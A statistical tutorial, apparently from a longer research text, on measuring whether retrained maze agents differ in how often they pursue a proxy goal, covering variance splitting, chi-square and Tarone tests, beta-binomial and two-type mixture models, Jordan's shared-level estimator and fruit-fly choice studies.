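Suppose a laboratory trains 20 maze agents that differ only in their seeds and runs each one on 50 choice tests. The share of tests in which an agent goes to the gem ranges from 48% to 72%. Luck alone would typically produce a gap about that wide even if all 20 agents had a proxy rate of 0.60, so the gap doesn't show that retraining changed their preferences. To show that agents differ, a tester has to find more spread among their observed rates than luck would produce.

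### Splitting the variance

A test counts as 1 if the agent pursues the proxy goal and 0 if it doesn't. For a randomly chosen agent on a randomly drawn level, the average score is the pooled rate *q* and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 in populations A, B and C.

An agent with proxy rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) around that rate. The average of *p*² over all agents is *q*² plus the variance of *p*, so

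average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *q* − *q*² − variance of *p*.

Moving the last term to the other side gives

*q*(1 − *q*) = variance of *p* + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance of *p* is the between-agent variance, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the within-agent variance. All agents in A have the same rate, so the between-agent variance is 0. In B, it is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.075 − 0.60)² = 0.0735 + 0.1103 = 0.184. A Beta(α, β) distribution has variance αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)), which for C is 6/(25 × 6) = 0.04. Dividing the between-agent variance by the total gives the intraclass correlation.

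| Population | Between-agent variance | Within-agent variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.184 | 0.056 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The intraclass correlation is also the ordinary correlation between two tests of the same agent on separately drawn levels. If an agent has gone to the proxy once, the chance that it does so again is *q* plus (1 − *q*) times the intraclass correlation. That chance is 60% in A, 91% in B and 67% in C.

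Two tests per agent are enough to estimate how much of the variance is within agents and how much is between them. As with repeated runs of one level, the within-agent variance is half the share of test pairs that disagree. That share would be about 48% in A, 11% in B and 40% in C.

### The spread that chance produces

When each agent has *m* tests on its own randomly drawn levels, the variance of the observed rates is

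between-agent variance + within-agent variance/*m*.

With 50 tests per agent, the variance of the observed rates in A is 0.24/50 = 0.0048, a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. About 95% of the agents would have observed rates between 46% and 74%, even though the agents do not differ. In C the variance is 0.04 + 0.20/50 = 0.044, a standard deviation of about 21 points, and in B the standard deviation is 43 points. Running more tests reduces only the part of the variance due to chance. With 1,000 tests per agent, the standard deviation would fall to 1.5 points in A but would still be 20 points in C.

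To estimate the between-agent variance, the tester subtracts the chance part from the observed variance. For an agent with observed rate *p̂*, an unbiased estimate of the chance part is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*m* − 1), and the tester averages this over the agents. In C the average would be about 0.004, leaving 0.044 − 0.004 = 0.04. If the agents hardly differ, the estimate can be slightly negative.

In a maze with accidental contact, this calculation is easiest with the raw shares, because correcting each agent's share first would also stretch the spread due to chance, and the binomial formula would no longer describe that spread. If the contact rate is 20%, dividing the resulting variance by 0.36 converts it to the scale of true proxy rates.

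### Testing for equal rates

The chi-square test compares the observed spread with the spread expected if all agents had the same rate. Let *k*ᵢ be the number of proxy choices that agent *i* made in *m* tests, and let *p̄* be the observed pooled rate. The statistic is

*X*² = Σ(*k*ᵢ − *mp̄*)² / (*mp̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

If *K* agents share one rate, *X*² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is *K* − 1. For 20 agents the average is 19, and *X*² exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time. Twenty agents from C with 50 tests each would give an *X*² of around 174.

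Hoel (1947), in *Discriminating Between Binomial Distributions*, studied this statistic for a related problem and required that the average counts of both outcomes not be small. The approximation is therefore doubtful for agents that almost never go to the proxy. A tester can instead simulate new counts thousands of times, giving every agent the pooled rate, and record how often *X*² is at least as large as the observed value.

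The number of usable tests may also vary, for instance because some agents left more episodes unfinished. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a closely related test that handles this well. If agent *i* has *m*ᵢ tests, the statistic is

*Z* = (Σ(*k*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ*p̄*)²/(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) − Σ*m*ᵢ) / √(2Σ*m*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − 1)).

When there are many agents and they all share one rate, *Z* is approximately standard normal. It gives more weight to agents with more tests. When all agents have the same number of tests, *Z* is a rescaled *X*², so *Z* and *X*² rank data sets in the same order.

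O'Neill's documentation for *Tarone.test*, a program that runs the test, includes an example with ten groups of 28 to 40 trials. If the groups were agents, their observed rates would range from 26% to 56%. The test gives a *Z* of 2.60 (p = 0.009), and a chi-square test on the same counts gives an *X*² of 20.8 with 9 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.014). Both tests reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal, although the intraclass correlation is only about 0.04.

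A small p-value shows that the agents differ, but the difference can be tiny. If the agents' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 20 agents with 1,000 tests each would usually be enough to reject equal rates, even though the intraclass correlation would be below 0.002. Agents that can't navigate can also add to the between-agent variance, so it makes sense to check step counts before testing for equal rates.

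### The beta-binomial model

Beyond rejecting equal rates, the tester can use the beta-binomial model to describe how the rates vary. In this model, each agent's proxy rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and the agent's tests are independent given that rate. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The average rate is then α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). Population C fits the model exactly, with an intraclass correlation of 1/(3 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.17.

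The model also improves the estimate of each agent's rate. An agent with *k* proxy choices in *m* tests has an estimated rate of (*k* + α)/(*m* + α + β), which lies between its observed rate and the population average. In C, an agent that never chooses the proxy in ten tests has an estimated rate of 3/15 = 0.20, as in the earlier table. An agent that chooses the proxy in 45 of 50 tests has an estimated rate of 48/55 = 0.87, close to its observed rate of 0.90.

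Toxicologists often face data similar to repeated tests of one agent. Garren, Smith and colleagues explain in *On a likelihood-based goodness-of-fit test of the beta-binomial model* that fetuses from one litter tend to have correlated outcomes. They add that it may be worth testing whether the beta-binomial model fits such data.

A beta distribution can match any mean and variance that a set of proxy rates could have, but it may still have the wrong shape. The beta distribution with population B's mean and variance has α = 0.18 and β = 0.12, which puts most agents very close to 0 or 1. Under this distribution, 36% of agents would go to the proxy in all 50 tests, compared with only about 5% in B. The share in B is lower because even its proxy-seeking agents go the other way once in twenty tests. The estimated intraclass correlation would be right, but predictions about individual agents would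 be too confident.

### Comparing two halves of the tests

A split-half correlation requires no formula for the chance spread. The tester divides each agent's tests into two halves, computes the agent's proxy rate in each, and correlates the two rates across agents. If the agents share one rate, luck in one half has no bearing on luck in the other, and the expected correlation is about zero. Otherwise, with *h* tests in each half, it is about

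between-agent variance / (between-agent variance + within-agent variance/*h*).

With 25 tests in each half, the correlation would be about 0.83 in C and 0.99 in B. With 5 in each half, it would be 0.50 in C and 0.94 in B. A low correlation can mean that the agents are similar or that there were too few tests, so reports need to give the number of tests alongside the correlation.

The halves should contain the same mix of levels, and a tester can do this by assigning levels at random. Neither half should contain near-copies of levels in the other. An agent will tend to treat two copies of a maze alike, which would raise the correlation even if its choices on new mazes were no more predictable.

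In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) used this method on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds and divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that were most accurate on the first half beat the overall average by only 0.02 percentage points on the second. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

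### When every agent plays the same levels

The chi-square test, Tarone's test and the beta-binomial model all assume that each agent is tested on its own random levels. Maze researchers often test every agent on the same levels, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their 1,000 test levels. This makes the comparison fairer, but the binomial formula then overstates how much the agents' scores should differ by chance.

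If every agent always went to the nearer object, all agents tested on the same 50 levels would get exactly the same score. But the binomial formula, with a pooled rate of 0.60, predicts a standard deviation of 6.9 points, because it includes the luck of drawing easy or hard levels, which is the same for every agent here.

In less extreme cases, let *q*ᵢ be the probability that a newly trained agent goes to the proxy on level *i*. If its choice on one level carries no information about its choices on the others, its observed rate over *n* shared levels has variance

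(1/*n*²) Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ).

The binomial benchmark, *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, is larger than this unless *q*ᵢ is the same on every level. For example, if 50 of 80 levels have *q*ᵢ = 0.9 and the other 30 have *q*ᵢ = 0.1, the pooled rate is again 0.60. The benchmark variance is 0.24/80 = 0.003, but the correct variance is 0.09/80 = 0.0011. This overestimate can hide real differences between agents. If their true proxy rates had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, their observed rates would vary as much as the benchmark predicts for identical agents, and the chi-square test would not detect the differences.

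Jordan found an error of similar size in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the binomial formula predicted about 2.5 times the actual variance in accuracy. Almost every network gets the easy images right, so these images contribute hardly any variance.

One solution is to draw new levels for each agent, which makes the binomial benchmark correct again. But this adds noise, because some agents will get more mazes where the gem is the likelier choice than others will. In the example with 80 levels, the chance variance would rise from 0.0011 to 0.003.

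### An estimator for shared levels

Jordan's estimator allows the tester to keep the shared levels. Jordan derived it for classification errors, where each network scores 1 on an image it mislabels and 0 on one it gets right. For goal choices, the agent scores 1 on a level where it goes to the proxy, and the error rate becomes the proxy rate. Let *V* be the variance of the observed rates across agents. The estimated between-agent variance is

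σ̂² = (*n*/(*n* − 1)) × (*V* − (1/*n*²) Σ*q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)).

An agent's observed rate is an average over *n* levels. Its variance is a sum of terms divided by *n*². The terms are *n* variances, one for each level, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different levels. The covariance of two levels is positive if agents that go to the proxy on one also tend to do so on the other. The estimator removes the *n* variances and rescales the rest to give the average covariance between different levels.

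Jordan proves that for two levels drawn independently at random, the expected covariance equals the variance of the agents' true rates. A general preference for the proxy affects an agent's results on many levels, so it contributes to the covariance, while a quirk that affects only one maze does not. In the example with 80 levels, an observed variance of 0.003 gives an estimated variance in true rates of (80/79) × (0.003 − 0.001125) = 0.0019. The square root is the standard deviation of 4.4 points that the chi-square test did not detect.

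Jordan's appendix also gives the estimator as a sum of covariances, but its divisor is half as large as it should be. The sum over all ordered pairs should be divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

The proof assumes that levels are drawn independently but almost nothing about the scores, so the estimator also works for returns or step counts if the tester replaces *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) with the variance of each level's scores. With few agents, the tester should divide by *K* − 1 instead of *K* when calculating *V* and the variance on each level. This hardly matters for 60,000 networks, but with eight agents, dividing by *K* would make the estimate one eighth too small.

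Jordan's classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, but a maze agent may sample its actions. Sampling doesn't bias the estimator. Suppose an agent goes to the proxy on level *i* with probability *r*ᵢ. Sampling adds the average of *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ) over the agents to the variance on that level. It adds the same amount, divided by *n*², to *V*, and the subtraction cancels the two. The covariances stay the same because the random draws on one level are independent of those on another. Sampling does make the estimate noisier, so it takes more levels to reach the same precision.

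However, the random draws have to be independent. If a program resets an agent's random number generator to the same state before every episode, an agent with an unlucky sequence could make the same odd move on many levels, which would look like a stable preference. Using a new random state for each episode easily avoids this.

### What Jordan found in image classifiers

The 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks had an average accuracy of 94.42% after 64 epochs, or passes through the training data. The most and least accurate differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. The standard deviation of accuracy across all the networks was 0.149 points on the test set, but Jordan estimated that it was only 0.033 points on the underlying distribution of images, so nearly all the apparent difference in quality came from which 10,000 images were in the test set.

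The table compares the two standard deviations, in percentage points, for several kinds of training. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. BERT is a pretrained language model, and Jordan fine-tuned each of two sizes 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training | On the test set | On the underlying distribution (estimated) |
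|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 |

On the test set, performance varied almost three times as much between retrained versions of the larger BERT as between those of the smaller one, but on the underlying distribution it varied ten times as much. Retraining the larger model several times and keeping the best version would therefore bring a real improvement. For the smaller model, the gain would mostly be luck, since the 15% of versions that did best on one set of examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another.

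Networks with nearly equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Jordan describes one CIFAR-10 image that 36.2% of the networks classified correctly and another that 60.7% classified correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Errors on different images were so close to independent that each network made about the same number of errors in total.

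Maze agents could each go to the proxy on 60% of levels, but on a different 60%. The between-agent variance in proxy rate would then be zero, even though retraining changed the agent's choice in many mazes. The tester could detect this by checking whether two agents disagree on the same level more often than two runs of one agent do. In that case, a developer could not find a safer agent by comparing proxy rates, but could still choose one that does well on the levels it will face.

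Jordan also found that retraining matters more when the test images differ from the training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches instead of photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on the main validation distribution. It was 0.181 and 0.179 on two other shifted collections, but only 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, which was meant to resemble the original.

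This is relevant to goal misgeneralization because a choice test also differs from the training conditions. However, the differences are small, and even the figure for sketches is far below the 20 points in population C. Accuracy on sketches still depends largely on what the networks learned from photographs. A choice test measures a preference that the training reward left undecided, so preferences could plausibly vary more, though the classifier results can't show whether they do.

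The networks that did well on one kind of shift were not generally the ones that did well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet, another shifted collection. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like images, but one score still explained only 14% of the variance in the other. An agent's proxy rate in one kind of choice test may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

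Changing any one source of randomness was enough to make retrained networks differ. After 64 epochs, changing only the initial weights produced about as much variation in test accuracy as changing the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the images together. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 had almost the same effect as changing the whole seed. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. If long training of maze agents is equally sensitive, researchers who want agents that differ can vary whichever part of the seed is most convenient.

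### Individual fruit flies

Biologists have used repeated choices to look for individual differences in animals with nearly identical genes. In *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015) studied whether individual fruit flies prefer to turn left or right. Their flies included inbred laboratory strains reared under essentially the same conditions. Chance events in the development of such flies are roughly analogous to the random seed in an agent's training.

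Each fly walked alone in a symmetrical Y-shaped maze for two hours, turning left or right each time it crossed the centre. A camera over a tray of 120 mazes recorded the turns. Buchanan and colleagues calculated each fly's share of right turns and compared the spread across flies with a binomial baseline. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled their flies and counted how often the spread fell below the baseline.

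In every strain, the flies differed significantly more than chance would predict, and some strongly preferred one side. The binomial baseline fits better here than for shared maze levels, because every choice is between the same two arms. But the turns follow one another in a single session, and a fly that tends to repeat its last turn could end up with a lopsided total without having a lasting preference. Buchanan and colleagues therefore also measured how well one turn predicted the next.

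Retesting deals with this problem more directly, because a short streak wouldn't last for days. Buchanan and colleagues found that the flies' biases persisted throughout their lives. Mating two left-biased flies did not produce left-biased offspring, so inheritance probably didn't explain the biases. When the researchers silenced certain neurons, more flies strongly preferred one direction, some left and others right. A change like this can leave the pooled share of right turns near one half, so a researcher who looked only at that share would miss it.

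The reported size of individual differences depends on the number of tests. *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila may reflect an adaptive bet-hedging strategy* describes an experiment in which 219 flies each chose between light and shade 24 times. The flies chose light 32% of the time on average, and a chi-square test rejected the hypothesis that they all chose it at the same rate, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. The paper attributes 44.2% of the variance to individual differences, which appears to mean the variance in rates over 24 tests. If so, individual differences make up only about 3% of the variance in single choices. In population C, likewise, they make up 17% of the variance in single choices but 91% of the variance in rates over 50 tests.

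A later study, *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, tested flies from ten strains in Y-mazes three times a week for three weeks. Individual flies' biases moved substantially around their own averages, which complicates the idea of a lifelong bias. The researchers therefore used a model to separate the initial differences between flies from the changes that build up from day to day, because a single session can't separate the two. A trained network with fixed weights can't drift like this, so if its proxy rate changes between sessions by more than chance would explain, the tester should look for a change in the levels or the test program.

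## Do the agents form distinct types or a continuum?

A large between-agent variance shows that retraining changes an agent's preference, but it doesn't show how the agents' proxy rates are distributed. For example, population C, whose rates form a smooth continuum, has the same mean and variance as population D, in which half of the agents have a rate of 0.40 and the other half a rate of 0.80.

In D, a developer can expect every new agent to be one of two kinds and learn how each kind behaves from a few examples. In C, a new agent could have almost any rate, including many that no earlier agent had. Distinct types would also suggest that training settles on one of two separate solutions, whereas a continuum would fit better with agents that weigh the same features differently.

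### A model with two types

The simplest mixture model has two types of agent. A share *w* of the agents have the higher proxy rate *p*₁, and the rest have the lower rate *p*₂. The probability that an agent makes *k* proxy choices in *m* tests is then

*P*(*k*) = (*m* choose *k*) × [*w* *p*₁^*k* (1 − *p*₁)^(*m* − *k*) + (1 − *w*) *p*₂^*k* (1 − *p*₂)^(*m* − *k*)].

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the agents, and the tester looks for the *w*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ that maximize it.

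Expectation-maximization finds these values by starting from a guess and repeating two steps. First, the tester uses the current values to calculate the probability that each agent belongs to the higher type, which is the *p*₁ term in the brackets divided by the sum of both terms. Then the tester re-estimates the three values, weighting each agent by its probability of belonging to each type. The new *w* is the average probability of belonging to the higher type. The new *p*₁ is the weighted number of proxy choices divided by the weighted number of tests, and *p*₂ is calculated the same way for the lower type. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so trying several starting guesses helps.

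In population D, the odds that an agent belongs to the 0.80 type start out even. Each proxy choice doubles them (0.8/0.4), and each intended choice divides them by three (0.6/0.2). An agent with 6 proxy choices in 10 tests has odds of 64 to 81, or a probability of 44%. The re-estimation step counts 4.4 of its tests and 2.6 of its proxy choices toward the higher type, and the rest toward the lower one. With 7 proxy choices in 10 tests the probability is 83%, and with 35 in 50 it is over 99.9%.

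Bayesian methods like those in *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) use the same kind of probability to assign each case to a type at random, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimates are.

Calculating the probability that an agent belongs to one of two types requires assuming that the types exist. In population B, where the two types choose the proxy at rates of 0.95 and 0.075, an agent with 5 proxy choices in 10 tests has an 82% chance of belonging to the lower type. But only about one agent in 5,000 from B would have that record. If several agents out of 100 had it, it would be reasonable to conclude that the two-type model is wrong.

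### One goal per agent, or one per episode

The mixture model assigns each agent one type, which applies to all of that agent's tests. If the model instead drew a new type for every test, all agents would have the same overall proxy rate, as in population A.

This distinction affects the formal definition of goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues proposed. They compare two explanations of a trajectory, the sequence of moves in one episode. One treats the system as an agent pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a "device" that simply maps what it observes to an action. Under the agent explanation, the probability of a trajectory τ is a sum over all the candidate goals *R*,

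*p*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is the prior probability of the goal. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test and the agent explanation is, on average over its trajectories, more probable than the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, where every accessible square was a candidate goal. They assumed that an agent takes one of the best steps towards its goal with probability 1 − ε, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square were goal-directed, compared with only 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they came across a memorised route.

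The formula covers a single trajectory. There are two ways to extend it to several trajectories from the same agent, τ₁, τ₂ and so on:

- One goal for the agent: Σ η(*R*) × *p*(τ₁ | *R*) × *p*(τ₂ | *R*) × …
- A new goal for each episode: [Σ η(*R*) *p*(τ₁ | *R*)] × [Σ η(*R*) *p*(τ₂ | *R*)] × …

Suppose there are only two goals, the proxy has a prior probability of 0.6, and an agent reaches the goal it is pursuing 95% of the time. The table gives the probability of two particular sequences of ten results.

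| Results | One goal for the agent | A new goal for each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ten proxy choices | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| Five of each, in a given order | 0.0000002 | 0.0008 |

Ten identical choices favour a lasting goal over a new goal each episode by about 70 to 1, while an even split favours a new goal each episode by more than 3,000 to 1. Averaging the log-probabilities of separate trajectories corresponds to assuming a new goal each episode, so an agent that picked a goal at random at the start of every episode would still count as goal-directed under the definition. This is reasonable if the aim is to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from incompetence, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a stable preference.

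Goals could also change within an episode. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), on which Langosco and colleagues based their definition, includes a model of an agent that switches goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). In one example, a triangle heads for a magenta balloon but turns towards a green one before it arrives. The path's natural log probability was −92.1 under the model of an agent with a fixed goal, −64.5 under that of a device and −30.3 under that of an agent that can switch. Without the switching model, Orseau and colleagues would have classified the path as a device's. Langosco and colleagues left switching out, and a choice test mostly avoids the issue because it records only which object the agent reaches first.

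### How many tests the types require

An agent's record in *m* tests is a count from 0 to *m*. However many agents a tester trains, the tester learns only what share of them has each count. These *m* + 1 shares add up to 1, so only *m* of them are independent. A model with *k* types has 2*k* − 1 unknowns, because each type has its own rate and *k* − 1 of the types' shares are free. The tester therefore needs at least 2*k* − 1 tests per agent, or three tests for two types and five tests for three types.

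*Mixtures of Experts Models* gives this counting argument and credits Teicher with proving in 1961 that 2*k* − 1 tests are also enough. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits Blischke, who published in 1964. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), later work extended the results to tests with more than two outcomes, so a tester could count "neither object" as a separate result.

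With one test per agent, the data determine only the average rate. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) points out that if this average is 0.5, any two groups whose rates average 0.5, weighted by group size, fit equally well. Two tests per agent also determine the variance of the rates, but infinitely many distributions still fit. For example, in all four populations below, 40% of agents would go to the proxy twice, 40% once to each goal, and 20% to the intended goal twice.

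| Population | Share going to the proxy in all of three tests |
|---|---|
| C, a continuum | 28.6% |
| D, half at 0.40 and half at 0.80 | 28.8% |
| 80% at 0.70 and 20% at 0.20 | 27.6% |
| 20% at 1 and 80% at 0.50 | 30.0% |

With only two tests per agent, many different parameter values fit the results equally well. Training more agents identifies this set of values more precisely, but doesn't show which of them is correct.

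If there are two types of agent, three tests are enough to find each type's rate and share, but they can't show that there are two types. A population with 57% of its agents at 0.77 and 43% at 0.37 would produce exactly the same results as C in three tests. A fourth test separates them in principle, but 21.2% of agents in the two-type population would go to the proxy all four times, compared with 21.4% in C, so detecting the difference would take thousands of agents. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) warns that the distribution of rates may be impossible to recover if the number of types has no limit. It adds that statisticians commonly get around this by assuming either a finite number of types or a smooth curve such as a beta distribution. Using either assumption here would mean assuming in advance whether the agents form types or a continuum.

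The assumption matters much less when each agent is tested many times. With 50 tests per agent, about 17% of the agents in C would choose the proxy between 28 and 32 times, but only about 1% of those in D would.

*On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that the threshold of 2*k* − 1 also holds when each test has its own probabilities, as would happen if all agents played the same set of different mazes. But a test only counts towards the threshold if no two types have the same probabilities on it, so a maze whose layout leads every agent to the gem doesn't count.

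Fitting a mixture also doesn't determine which type gets which label, because swapping the two types' labels, along with their rates and shares, doesn't change the likelihood. In mazes, calling the type with the higher proxy rate "proxy-seeking" fixes the labels.

### Two tests and equal error rates

A tester with only two tests per agent can still estimate a two-type model by also assuming that both types make errors at the same rate. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) sets out such a model for people who choose between gambles. Each person truly prefers one option but mistakenly chooses the other with the same probability *e*, whichever option they prefer.

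Applied to agents, let *w* be the share that truly prefer the proxy. Then the results of two tests have the probabilities

- both proxy: *w*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *w*)*e*²
- proxy, then intended: *e*(1 − *e*)
- intended, then proxy: *e*(1 − *e*)
- both intended: *we*² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)².

The two results differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). This reversal rate doesn't depend on *w*, so it gives *e*. The pooled rate is *q* = *w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*, so *w* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

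| Population | Reversal rate | Estimated *e* | Estimated share preferring the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 0.40 | 100% |
| B | 11% | 0.06 | 61% |
| C | 40% | 0.28 | 72% |

In A, the model correctly finds a single type with a proxy rate of 0.60. It also does well in B, where 60% of the agents are proxy-seeking and the true error rates are 0.05 and 0.075. In C, it finds two types that don't exist, with proxy rates of 0.72 and 0.28. It gives the same answer in D because D has the same reversal rate as C. D does have two types, but their proxy rates are 0.80 and 0.40, so their error rates are 0.20 and 0.40, not equal as in the model's answer.

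Birnbaum argues that the model is testable because it predicts that both orders of reversal are equally common. In one of his invented examples, 25 of 100 people switch in one direction and 5 in the other, which contradicts the model. This check makes sense for people, who may learn or get tired during a session. But for a network with fixed weights, tested on randomly drawn levels, the two orders are equally likely whether or not there are types, so the model would pass the check even in C.

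Equal error rates are therefore a strong assumption, and Birnbaum reports that he and Gutierrez found that some people make more errors than others. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids the assumption in a model of repeated yes-or-no judgments by language models. The model has one error rate for items whose true answer is yes and another for items whose true answer is no, so it requires at least three judgments of each item.

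In mazes, the assumption is most plausible when all errors are accidents. If every agent has one fixed goal but hits the other object by accident in 20% of episodes, both types have an error rate of 0.20, and 32% of agents would reverse their choice. A tester can measure the accident rate with the invisible-object test and compare it with the *e* estimated from reversals. If *e* is clearly higher, the agents aren't fully committed to one goal.

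Even without a model, a very low reversal rate limits how many agents can have intermediate proxy rates. An agent with a proxy rate between 0.25 and 0.75 reverses its choice at least 37.5% of the time. If only 2% of all agents reverse, at most about 5% of all agents can have rates in that range, so nearly all must lean strongly one way or the other. In B, where 11% reverse, the limit is about 30%.

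Birnbaum notes that the same equations can describe many people with different preferences, or one person whose preference changes between blocks of trials. They can also describe one agent that runs each of many levels twice, such as the agent in the earlier example, which goes to the proxy 90% of the time on some levels and 10% on the others. The two types are then types of level rather than of agent, so the tester has to keep repeated runs of one level separate from tests on different levels.

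### Comparing the mixture with a continuum

With enough tests per agent, the tester can check whether the counts are better fit by a two-type mixture or by a beta-binomial model, in which the agents' rates follow a smooth beta distribution.

The usual likelihood-ratio test can't be used to compare the beta-binomial with the two-type mixture. The test doubles the difference in log-likelihood between a larger model and a smaller one and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. This requires the smaller model to be a special case of the larger one, but the beta-binomial is not a special case of the mixture.

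The test also fails when comparing one type with two, even though one type is a special case of two. If the second type has a share of zero, its rate can take any value without affecting the fit. If both types have the same rate, their shares can take any value. The usual chi-square result assumes that the smaller model gives every parameter a single value and that none of these values is at the edge of its range. Its p-values can therefore be misleading here, no matter how many agents there are.

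A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-square distribution with simulations:

1. Fit both models to the real counts and record how much higher the mixture's log-likelihood is.
2. Use the fitted beta-binomial to simulate a thousand data sets, each with the same number of agents and tests as the real one.
3. Fit both models to every simulated data set and record the same difference.
4. Count how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

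If this happens in only 1% of the simulations, the beta-binomial is a poor explanation of the mixture's advantage. The tester should then run the reverse test, simulating from the fitted mixture. Both models may fail, which would suggest that the population has some other shape. If neither fails, there are too few data to choose between them.

Held-out likelihood shows which model better predicts new agents. The tester fits both models to most of the agents, calculates the probability each model gives to the remaining agents' counts, and repeats this with different groups until every agent has been held out. The tester should hold out whole agents, because splitting an agent's tests between the fitting and held-out data would make the comparison partly measure how well the models learn that agent's rate.

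In population B, the two-type mixture would fit better than the beta-binomial. A beta-binomial with the same mean and variance predicts too many perfect records and too few nearly perfect ones. With 50 tests per agent, the probability that an agent chooses the proxy exactly 47 times is 13% under the true two-type model, but only about 2% under the beta-binomial. Like the chi-square test, this comparison works best when each agent gets its own random levels.

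Comparing mixtures with different numbers of types isn't enough to rule out a continuum. *Mixtures of Experts Models* describes an analysis of yearly reports of marijuana use by 237 teenagers. In the best kind of model, the log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data while allowing for uncertainty in its parameters, was −613.7 with one group, −596.5 with two and −599.4 with three. The chapter concludes that the teenagers form two groups, one made up largely of people who never use the drug. Two groups clearly describe the data better than one, but no model in the comparison allowed the teenagers to vary continuously.

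If a tester fits only mixtures to population C, the best-fitting number of types will tend to increase with more data, because it takes many types to approximate a smooth curve closely. So an estimate that keeps rising as data are added is a sign of a continuum.

The two-type model also requires every agent of a type to have exactly the same proxy rate, which is stricter than most people's idea of types and unlikely in real networks. A more realistic model gives each type its own beta distribution, so that one group might vary between 0.85 and 0.99 and the other between 0.02 and 0.15. This model has five unknowns instead of three. If the two distributions overlap enough, it becomes a continuum, and whether the agents form "types" is partly a matter of definition.

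### Counting peaks

Hartigan's dip test checks whether the distribution of proxy rates has more than one peak, without assuming that it follows a particular curve. The test compares the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of agents at or below each rate, with the closest cumulative distribution that a single-peaked distribution could have. The "dip" is the largest vertical gap between the two. Zhao, Qin and colleagues apply the test to retrained language models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026).

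The p-value depends on how large the dip would be by chance alone. In *dip.test*, the documentation for a widely used program, Maechler explains that the p-values come from simulated samples of a uniform distribution. Because a uniform distribution is continuous, its samples almost never contain two identical values. Observed proxy rates often repeat, since an agent with ten tests can have only eleven possible rates.

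The program counts such ties as evidence of separate peaks. In Maechler's example, the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a p-value of 0. The same problem arises when the agents have no types. Suppose a tester runs 100 agents from population A ten times each. About 25 will have an observed rate of 0.6, 21 a rate of 0.7 and 20 a rate of 0.5. A distribution with one peak can jump suddenly only at that peak, so it can't match several large groups of tied values. The dip would be around 0.1, about twice the significance threshold for a continuous sample of this size, and the test would find several peaks even though the agents are identical.

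One solution is to simulate the p-value from counts. The tester fits a beta-binomial with a single peak, uses it to simulate agents with the same number of tests as the real ones, and compares the simulated dips with the real agents' dip. A quicker alternative is to add a small random number to each rate, which spreads tied rates over the gaps between possible values.

Too few tests per agent can also hide real types. In population D, five tests per agent produce a single peak, at a count of 4. Ten tests produce two peaks, at 4 and 8, but the dip between them is shallow: about 10% of agents have a count of 6, compared with 13% at 4 and 16% at 8. With 50 tests, almost no agents have counts midway between the peaks.

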